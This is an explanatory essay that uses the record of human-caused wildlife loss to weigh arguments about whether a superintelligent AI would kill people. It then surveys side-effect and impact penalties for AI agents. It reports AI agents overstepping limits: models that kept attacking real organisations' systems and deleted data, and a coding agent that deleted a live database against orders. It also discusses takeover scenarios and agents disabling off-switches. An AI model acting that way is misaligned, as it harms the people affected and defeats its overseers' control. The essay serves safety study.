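Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a "gorilla problem". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him as saying that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago. The gorillas' future now depends on what people do. In a New York Times article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Russell worried about machines that have more information and foresight than people and pursue whatever objective people give them. He dismissed the film plot in which a robot decides to hate humans.

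Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Combined, these versions make an argument in five steps:

1. People control the future of other species because people are more intelligent (Russell).
2. People have ruined many species without wishing them any harm (Hawking's ants, and most of the wildlife record).
3. An AI could become far more capable than people and have aims that do not include human welfare (all four writers).
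4. Extra matter, energy and land help with almost any aim, and people contain, occupy or depend on all of these (Yudkowsky, Soares).
5. Such an AI would therefore kill people or wreck the places they live in, unless it valued people for their own sake (Yudkowsky, Soares).

The wildlife record strongly supports step 2 and illustrates step 4, since farms spread over other species' land for reasons unrelated to those species. It offers no evidence for step 3, which depends on how AI systems come to have aims. Someone who already accepts steps 3 and 4 could reach the conclusion without knowing anything about wildlife. The record mainly removes the comforting assumption that large-scale destruction requires malice.

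Hawking's ants die as a side effect, but Yudkowsky's remark about atoms fits killing for use at least as well as it fits killing by side effect. Whalers, for example, boiled down whales because the animals contained something they could sell. The share of wildlife loss caused by side effects is therefore the right comparison for Hawking's ants. Yudkowsky's remark is better compared with the larger share for all non-hostile loss, which includes killing for use.

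In his 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that an indifferent AI might burn plants, animals and people as fuel, which would be killing for use. It might also enclose the sun to collect its energy, and the Earth would freeze as a side effect. He gave another reason that is more like those behind the campaigns against wolves. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build a second, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to guard against a rival.

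### Machines that people train

Natural selection never favoured humans for being good to frogs, but AI companies train their models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the responses people find helpful. Models could therefore treat people very differently from how people treat frogs.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that behaving well 95 per cent of the time in training does not make an AI 95 per cent good. In their view, a much more capable AI would have options that never came up in training, and the most efficient way to achieve almost any aim would not involve flourishing people.

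Nobody can settle that dispute by studying wildlife. Training is the largest difference between the two cases, so a share of wildlife harm can't be converted into a probability of disaster from AI. The share describes what humans did when nothing had shaped them to look after other species.

### What people pay to save other species

People are not wholly indifferent to wildlife. They spend more than $121 billion a year on conservation, according to *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024). That is roughly 0.1% of the world economy.

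Langhammer and colleagues combined 186 studies containing 665 trials. Each trial compared how a measure of biodiversity changed under a conservation project with how it would probably have changed without one.

| Result with conservation | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Improved, and did better than without the project | 45.4% |
| Declined, but more slowly than without the project | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
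| Improved, but less than without the project | 11.6% |
| Declined, and did worse than without the project | 20.6% |

Conservation helped in two-thirds of trials. Controlling introduced species and troublesome native ones had the largest effect. The University of Oxford's *Landmark study definitively shows that conservation actions are effective* (2024) gives the example of two Florida islands where loggerhead turtles nested much more successfully as soon as managers controlled predators.

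People trying to help a species can harm it when they don't understand its surroundings. In India, workers pulled up an invasive seaweed, which broke into pieces and spread. Seahorses became scarcer in some protected waters because protection also benefited the octopuses that eat them.

Half of the 186 studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Only five dealt with the sustainable use of species, and their combined result was inconclusive. The evidence is therefore weakest for hunting and fishing, and for much of the tropics, where many threatened species live.

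Successful conservation projects have not been enough to reverse the overall decline. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) found that six times as many animal species had moved into a worse Red List category as into a better one. Almost all the species that improved had conservation measures in place, but very few had fully recovered.

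Two other studies estimate how wildlife would have fared without conservation. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* estimates that land vertebrates would have deteriorated at least a fifth faster. *A global indicator of species recovery* scores a sample of species from 0 to 100 per cent recovered. Their average score fell from 64 per cent in 1950 to 45 per cent in 2020, but would have fallen to 30 per cent without conservation. By that estimate, conservation prevented 15 of a possible 34 points of loss, or about 44 per cent, although the sample was chosen as an example and may not represent other species.

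People have both harmed and helped the gorillas in Russell's analogy. Both gorilla species are Critically Endangered, largely because of poaching, disease and the loss of forest. But rangers and vets have helped one subspecies, the mountain gorilla, grow to more than 1,000 animals.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI that cared even slightly about people could spare them. In a reply to Soares's essay, he guessed that killing everyone would increase a powerful AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, because almost everything it could use lies beyond Earth. Keeping the planet habitable while the AI built up its industry might delay it by about a month.

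Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Conservation spending is more than a billion times that, yet it fails to protect many species because protecting them is expensive. Saving a rainforest frog, for example, can mean giving up farmland. An AI that could spread through space would give up almost nothing by sparing people, so a faint preference for their survival could be enough for it to let them live. Christiano acknowledges that a faint dislike could be enough for it not to.

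He expects an AI's aims to be messy, as human aims are, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of them would favour people. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares defend near-certainty. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but thinks extinction is unlikely.

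Yudkowsky has replied that an AI that cares slightly is as hard to engineer as one that cares fully. In *Transcript*, a record of a question session for the Bankless podcast, he compares it to writing an operating system that is usually the old, simple DOS but occasionally Windows 11, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

He and Soares also doubt that slight concern would take a form people welcome. They argue that conservationists with enough power would probably edit nature by removing the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that was fond of people might likewise keep them but alter them to suit itself. The debate over deliberate extinction only partly supports this. The researchers who mostly favoured eliminating the screwworm were much more cautious about mosquitoes and rats, so concern for nature does not always lead people to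 want to redesign it.

Another difficulty is that a tiny proportion of an enormous total can still be a lot. Suppose an AI could reach a billion galaxies and would lose one by sparing Earth, and that it values human survival at a thousandth of what its first galaxy is worth to it. If every galaxy is worth as much as the first, it will not spare people, even though it would lose only a billionth of what it could have. If each extra galaxy matters less, so that the last is worth a millionth of the first, it will spare them. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the AI has diminishing returns like these or reserves a share of its resources for each of its aims, as a government does for parks.

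### Survival as a low standard

Most species have survived human expansion so far. Recorded extinctions since 1500 equal about half a per cent of the species on the Red List, although many more are threatened. People would also be hardy by the standards of wildlife because, like rats and coyotes, they live in many places and eat almost anything.

But some species survive only because people haven't yet had the means or a reason to use them or their habitat. Soares makes this point about cows, which people keep partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful. Horses lost that protection when cars and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Many of today's horses exist because people enjoy having them, so the argument again depends on whether an AI would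 care.

A species' survival is also a poor measure of how its members fare. White-rumped vultures still exist, but India has only about one five-hundredth as many as it did in 1992. The same proportional decline in humans would leave about 16 million people alive out of more than eight billion. The survival of other species is some reassurance against the total extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but very little against the death of most people.

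### Trade with a stronger party

People can negotiate, which wolves could not do with ranchers. An AI might find people's labour, knowledge or cooperation useful, especially while it still depended on power stations and factories that people ran. If AI systems improve gradually, that dependence could last a long time, and several competing AIs might all have reasons to make agreements with people.

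Soares accepts that trade could happen but expects it to end once an AI can make something more useful from the same resources, such as a machine that needs nothing in return. His examples of cows and horses fit this better than wild animals do, since people fed and sheltered them in exchange for milk or work. Horses had no way to hold people to the arrangement after tractors arrived. People could try to secure terms from an AI while they still have something it needs, but that would help only if the terms remained enforceable later. Wildlife provides no example either way, because no other species has ever made a contract with humans.

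### One species' behaviour

All the evidence about how a highly intelligent species treats others comes from humans, so fifty thousand threatened species do not count as fifty thousand independent tests. We can learn a good deal from them about how humans treat other species, but much less about how highly intelligent species do so in general.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected cases that forecasters might use to estimate the risk from superhuman AI, but acknowledged that such an AI would have no real precedent and that some of the cases may be only analogies. The wildlife record, too, may be only an analogy. It can show that a kind of disaster is possible, but not how likely it is.

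The lack of precedent also weakens the case for optimism. Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, care somewhat about weaker creatures. Yudkowsky thinks this care depended on particular features of human evolution, such as small groups in which people exchanged favours. Neither can check his view against a second example. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable. They run Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will contribute to the danger, but that interest doesn't make their complaint wrong. One way to answer the complaint is to look at how AI systems already behave.

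### People as wolves rather than frogs

People could switch an AI off, retrain it or build a competitor, so an AI with aims of its own might regard them much as a sheep farmer regards wolves. The average share of wildlife harm that comes from hostile killing is a bad guide to that situation, because most species in the average, such as frogs in a forest burned for ranching, never threatened anybody's property.

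Suppose that 300 of 10,000 threatened species compete with people, and that hostile killing does half of the harm to those 300 and none to the rest. If each species counts equally, hostile killing causes 1.5 per cent of the total harm. It would cause half the losses of a newcomer that resembled the 300, and none of the losses of one that resembled the frogs. The real proportions are unknown, but the cases of wolves and thylacines suggest that hostile killing causes a far larger share of the harm to competitors than to the average threatened species.

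Christiano thinks conflict is more likely than pure indifference to cause mass death. An AI only somewhat stronger than people might threaten them to make them back down, or might have no reliable way to make them harmless except by killing them. AIs at war with each other might seize what people need to live, since a lead of a few days could decide the war. A vastly more powerful AI could keep people under control with a tiny share of its resources. On this view, the danger of deliberate removal is greatest when an AI can defeat people but still has reason to fear them. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he puts less weight on long conflicts.

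An AI would not have to hate people to remove them. The thylacine's fate suggests that a mistaken belief about the danger they pose can be enough. The broader warning that an AI could ruin people without malice therefore holds, but "indifference" is the wrong word for an AI that kills people because of what they might do. The distinction matters for impact penalties, which researchers designed mainly to limit side effects.

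### What AI agents have done so far

Today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, already cause some harm while pursuing other aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

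In July 2026 Anthropic called the three cases it then knew of closer to operational failures. By September it judged that the models had behaved recklessly, continuing the task even when this could do harm, and had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had aims beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they had done.

None of these cases resembles hostility, but not all of them are well described as side effects. A model that breaks into a stranger's system to get something it needs for its task is using the victim, as a whaler uses a whale. Deleting data is a clearer case of incidental damage. One model mistook a real company for its fictional target because they had the same name, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

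A similar loss happened in ordinary office work. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data, and the company's chief executive apologised.

The models had plenty of warning, unlike the farmers who unknowingly poisoned India's vultures. When Anthropic reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model stopped its attack on its own once it concluded that the systems were real, but it usually carried on in the reruns. The model that had deleted records went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

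In these exercises, testers had asked for a cyberattack, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were absent. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A wider search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate.

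In a recreated exercise that the models could solve only by going outside its permitted limits, the most reckless model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but the bias decreased when the company added more training meant to instil good behaviour.

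## How side-effect penalties for AI agents work

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. If the robot earns reward only for delivering the box, it will probably knock the vase over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to explain how an AI system can do damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

Such a robot learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. The designer's reward formula has a term for the box but none for the vase, so breaking the vase to save one second scores higher than going around it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective like this "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

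The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or gouge a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

Some researchers therefore proposed penalizing the agent for any change to its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues gave reasons to expect this to help. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to do harm than good. The same accidents also matter in very different jobs. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

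### Charging for change

An impact penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from the reward:

total reward = R − λ × d(s, b)

R is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, and b is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The function d measures how far apart s and b are. The number λ (lambda) sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of change. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes most proposals as fitting this form.

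Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette, because it couldn't break the eggs. With a suitable penalty, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a second by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

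### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. This works in a room where nothing moves except the agent, but elsewhere the agent can get more reward by preventing changes that have nothing to do with it. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The eaten dish is a permanent change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

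Another baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a version that uses a world where nobody ever switched the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to intervene.

However, this baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own good work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. It lifts the vase off and collects the reward. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so the penalty applies at every later step while the vase stays intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this offsetting.

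*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that removes the incentive to undo the rescue. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and none for leaving it safe afterwards.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything further, so the penalty never includes the breakage. The usual remedy is to simulate the future after each action and compare it with the future after doing nothing.

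Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a gap in this remedy. In their example, an agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it.

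So an agent should close the door again but not undo the rescue of the vase. Lindner and colleagues explain that opening the door is a means to completing the task, whereas keeping the vase intact is the task's purpose. A penalty can distinguish the two only if it includes some information about that purpose. Lindner and colleagues suggest mapping causes and effects and forbidding the agent to undo any effect of reaching the goal, but this works only for tasks with a definite end.

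Inaction baselines also work poorly when doing nothing is unsafe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. On a winding road, a crash is the default outcome at every moment, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway.

Governments have a similar problem with biodiversity offsets, where "no net loss" can mean very different things depending on which future a regulator compares the result to.

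### Measuring the difference

Directly comparing two states of the environment gives arbitrary results because the comparison depends on how the designer describes them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can count as either constant or constantly changing. Several researchers instead measured what the agent could still do.

One such measure is whether the agent can return to the baseline. Its weakness is that the first irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more vases.

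Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n possible states x of the world. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it is γ^k, where k is the number of steps needed and γ is a number slightly below 1, so distant states count for less. The "max" means the penalty counts only losses of reachability.

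Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of N extra goals, which can be random, and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never pursues these goals. The reasoning is that a broken machine or an injured worker makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones the designer forgot to mention.

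This penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals, which helps deter it from resisting shutdown. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve every extra goal much better than one that lets the designers shut it down, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

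### Both penalties in a room of six squares

Suppose a room has squares A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F directly below them. A robot starts at A and has to reach C, and a vase stands on B. The robot earns 1 point for reaching C, loses 0.1 for each move and loses nothing for waiting. Going through B breaks the vase, but it takes only two moves and earns 0.8. Going around through D, E and F takes four moves and earns 0.6, so without a side-effect penalty the robot breaks the vase.

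The relative reachability penalty is the fraction of the room's possible states that the robot can no longer reach. The room has 11 states, because the robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once it is broken. The robot can reach all 11 while the vase is intact but only six after it steps on B, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going around the vase brings no penalty, because the robot can always walk back.

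Attainable utility preservation here uses two extra goals: standing on D while the vase is intact, and standing on F. Each goal scores 0.9^k, where k is the number of moves the robot still needs. At A, the first goal is one move away and scores 0.9, and the second is three moves away and scores 0.729. If the robot steps on B, the first goal becomes impossible and scores 0, while the second is now two moves away and scores 0.81. The average change is (0.9 + 0.081)/2, or about 0.49. The final move to C adds about 0.05.

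Going around also incurs charges, because each of its four moves brings one goal closer or takes it further away. The total is 0.37. With 0.99 in place of 0.9, distance matters much less:

| Penalty | Charge for breaking the vase | Charge for going around | Values of λ at which the robot goes around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (can or can't reach) | 0.45 | 0 | Above 0.44 |
| Attainable utility, 0.9 per move | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.22 to 1.62 |
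| Attainable utility, 0.99 per move | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.43 to about 15 |

Below these ranges the robot breaks the vase, and above them it stays at A because the penalty for moving exceeds the reward for arriving. Turner and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their experiments, where low values of γ led to heavy penalties for ordinary movement and a γ of about 0.996 worked best in one of their test worlds.

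### Later tasks and other people's goals

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that people mind side effects because someone may want to use the room afterwards. They give the agent a bonus for staying able to do a later task that it doesn't yet know. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that comes from tasks such as putting flowers in it.

With the bonus alone, the agent might interfere by taking the sushi from the customer to keep it available for a later task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count a later task only to the extent that it would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. They proved that, in any world without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere. In such worlds it also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, so the approach is mainly a better justification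 for the older formula.

Amodei and colleagues had already noted that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to others, and that an agent need not avoid a side effect everybody likes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by adding to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others in its environment will be able to do afterwards. The weight on this estimate can make the agent anything from self-centred to selfless. Unlike a penalty on change itself, this method can distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, but somebody has to decide who counts as "others" and work out what they want.

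### Tests in small worlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in grid worlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a puzzle where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside.

Krakovna and colleagues tested different penalties on this puzzle in 2018. A penalty for being unable to return to the baseline failed with every baseline they tried. Moving the box in either direction made the original arrangement impossible to restore, so both routes received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both led the agent to push the box aside.

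Turner and colleagues compared design choices in five grid worlds. Each column in the table is one world, and "yes" means the agent behaved as the designers wanted:

| Penalty | Keeps the box movable | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't undo the vase rescue | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
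| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, nothing since the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, nothing since the start | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The failures match the weaknesses of each baseline. Relative reachability did badly here partly because of its original baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. The comparison is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals.

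They also found that five random extra goals were enough in the box world. If goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate a huge number before one happened to resemble "leave the box movable". The result suggests that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

The future-task method also did well, but it was hard to scale. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can get boxes permanently stuck. An exact calculation avoided all side effects in the puzzle with two boxes, but ran out of memory with three. A small neural network that approximated the calculation could run with three boxes, but the agent got about one of them stuck per game on average.

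### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces SafeLife, a larger test built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Disturbing one cell can destroy a pattern several squares away. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its points, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them, from 0 for no damage to 1 for the maximum.

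Wainwright and Eckersley tested a simple side-effect penalty that used the starting state as its baseline. In levels where the existing patterns were stable and the task was to create new ones, setting the penalty weight λ to 1 reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 48 to 42 per cent. With λ at 2, the side-effect score fell to 0.13, but the agents completed only 27 per cent of the task.

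The penalty did much worse in levels where new yellow cells kept appearing on their own. In the removal task, disturbance to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91 when λ was 0.5, because agents destroyed the new growth to keep the level as they had found it. In levels where agents only had to find the exit, even a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without protecting the green patterns.

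Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single extra goal. They obtained it from a neural network that compressed views of the game into one number, so it contained no instructions about green cells. The table compares the results with those of an agent that learned in the same way without a penalty:

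| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Agents trained with Wainwright and Eckersley's kind of penalty did less damage than this in some of the stable levels, but they earned less reward, and usually none where new cells kept appearing.

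Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so most of the results don't show how well the method works elsewhere. In a separate test with a new level in every game, the method still reduced side effects. When the penalty weight λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight extra goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers because adding goals had helped in the grid worlds. They warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

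### Objections to penalising change

Lindner and colleagues argue that measuring the size of a change can't replace judging whether the change is bad. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each tonne of waste. One process releases a tonne of poison, and another releases three tonnes of oxygen at the same rate of production. The system is penalised less for the poison. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, only makes shutting the plant more attractive. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that is a change too.

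Attainable utility preservation could avoid this if the designer chose extra goals that reflected what people care about, such as clean water. But impact penalties were meant to spare designers from writing down everything people care about.

A second problem is that small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. A robot that crosses a field may alter the weather weeks later, so a detailed enough comparison would penalize it heavily for every step. This gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world only in broad terms and comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned the comparison of probabilities into a working penalty.

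Choosing λ is also risky. A cautious engineer might start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the six-square room, with the attainable-utility penalty at 0.9 per move, an engineer who started at 2.2 and lowered λ by 0.5 at a time would see the robot stand still at 1.7 and break the vase at 1.2, having skipped the safe range in between. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range of λ could be very small and hard to find safely.

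A 2023 review, *Low impact agency*, concluded that researchers still had trouble defining low impact, let alone achieving it. Most of the original methods date from 2016 to 2021, when researchers typically trained an agent from scratch in a small simulated world.

### Penalties for agents that use language models

Many of today's agents are language models that read files, run code and send emails, sometimes harming the companies whose systems they work on. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that existing impact measures don't suit these agents. The measures work in grid worlds because the agent or its designer can observe the whole state. An agent on a company's network sees little more than the replies to its own commands, so nobody can list the states it could reach. Osogami found little research on impact measures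 for such settings and proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own, since its actions are easier to observe than their effects.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, found a way to keep the form of attainable utility preservation without having to list states. They replace the extra goals with any functions that give an action a score. The scores can come from a simple rule or a smaller language model. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

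usefulness − λ × Σ |score of the action − score of the default action|

where the default action is a cautious one such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a disk. Deleting an old folder has a usefulness of 0.9, archiving it 0.7, and asking the owner 0.2. Asking is the default. Three scorers each rate asking at 1. They rate archiving at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, a total difference of 0.5 from asking, and deleting at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a total difference of 2.4. With λ at zero, the agent deletes the folder. With λ at 0.2, deleting is worth 0.9 − 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.42 and archiving is worth 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the agent archives the folder. With λ at 2, it asks the owner.

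Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. The designer sets a target rate of harm, and after each decision λ changes by a step size times the difference between the harm done and the target. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, and λ stays level only if one action in 20 does harm. If harm is more frequent, λ rises until the agent always chooses the default.

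They proved that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the target, even if someone deliberately picks the situations the agent faces. In the example, if λ starts at zero and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 2, the rate of harm over the first 1,000 decisions can't exceed 7.1 per cent. This largely removes the need to choose λ in advance.

However, the proof holds only if something detects the harm after each action, though the method tolerates some delay and error. The default action must also be harmless, as in the older penalties. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and an agent that keeps to a 5 per cent limit can still delete an irreplaceable database. The penalty also retains a weakness that Lindner and colleagues criticised. It uses the absolute difference between scores, so it penalises even an action that the scorers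 consider better than the default.

### Teaching agents what their tools change

A different approach is to tell the agent which actions have lasting effects. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool carries one of four labels:

| Label | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates something from its inputs | Working out the date of "next Friday" | Don't use it if the answer is already known |
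| Read | Looks at something without changing it | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving a meeting | Look at the item first |
| Destructive | Does something irreversible | Sending an email or deleting an event | Propose it and wait for the user to agree |

A tool's designer labels sending an email as destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the recipient has read the message. The designer also records whether using a tool twice has the same result as using it once, and which items the tool reads or changes. A program can use the label and these two details to replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent broke a rule.

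Kovalenko and Redchych used examples from this office to train small language models that anyone can download. After training, one of them, Qwen3-4B, completed 99 per cent of tasks like those it was trained on, up from 53 per cent. In a simulated online shop whose tools it had never seen, it completed 83 per cent, up from 74. Training the models to avoid specific bad actions added nothing beyond what they learned from good examples.

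Describing tools this way takes far less work than listing every possible accident, because each tool needs only a label and those two details. But a single label can't cover the many effects of a general-purpose tool such as a command line. The training also carried over only partly to new tools. Models that had learned to ask before using particular tools in the office asked much less often in the shop, where the irreversible actions included placing orders and issuing refunds. Adding the labels to the models' tool descriptions helped only a little.

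## Which kinds of wildlife harm such penalties would have prevented

A robot with an impact penalty goes around the vase because the detour takes little extra effort. Some harm to wildlife was similarly easy to avoid. Prawn trawlers in northern Australia gave up about 6 per cent of their prawns to spare nearly all the turtles, and Indian farmers could have treated their cattle with meloxicam long before the government banned ketoprofen, which is toxic to vultures. But a company that wants to grow soya where a forest stands usually has no similarly easy way to spare the forest.

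We can judge where a penalty would have made a difference by treating the person in each case as an AI agent with the same goals and knowledge, which loses reward for changing its surroundings. The weight on the penalty, λ, is high enough to matter but low enough for the agent to do ordinary work. The table compares relative reachability, which penalises the agent for putting futures out of reach, with attainable utility preservation, which penalises it for changing what it could achieve. The last column is a fixed impact limit, a cap on total change that the agent cannot exceed for any reward. Nobody has run these cases as experiments, so the entries are judgements about what each rule implies.

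| Kind of harm | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation | Fixed impact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land conversion | Partly: charges for species lost for good, but little for scrub that can regrow | Partly: also charges for what the new farm makes possible | Yes, if one limit covers the whole forest |
| Bycatch | Rarely: one boat's catch seldom decides a species' fate | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, if the whole fleet shares the limit and someone counts the dead |
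| Pollution | Not until someone discovers the effect | Not until someone discovers the effect | Not until someone discovers the effect |
| Killing for use | Prevents extinction, but not a collapse just short of it | Discourages a collapse, but also charges for ordinary catches | Yes, as a catch quota |
| Extermination | Only if λ is high enough to stop the job | Only if λ is high enough to stop the job | Only by forbidding the job |

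The entries for relative reachability also depend on how the designer describes the world. If the description includes whether each whale is alive, every kill is irreversible and the penalty discourages all whaling. If it includes only the number of whales, there is almost no penalty for a catch that the population can replace.

### A farm that pays for lost species

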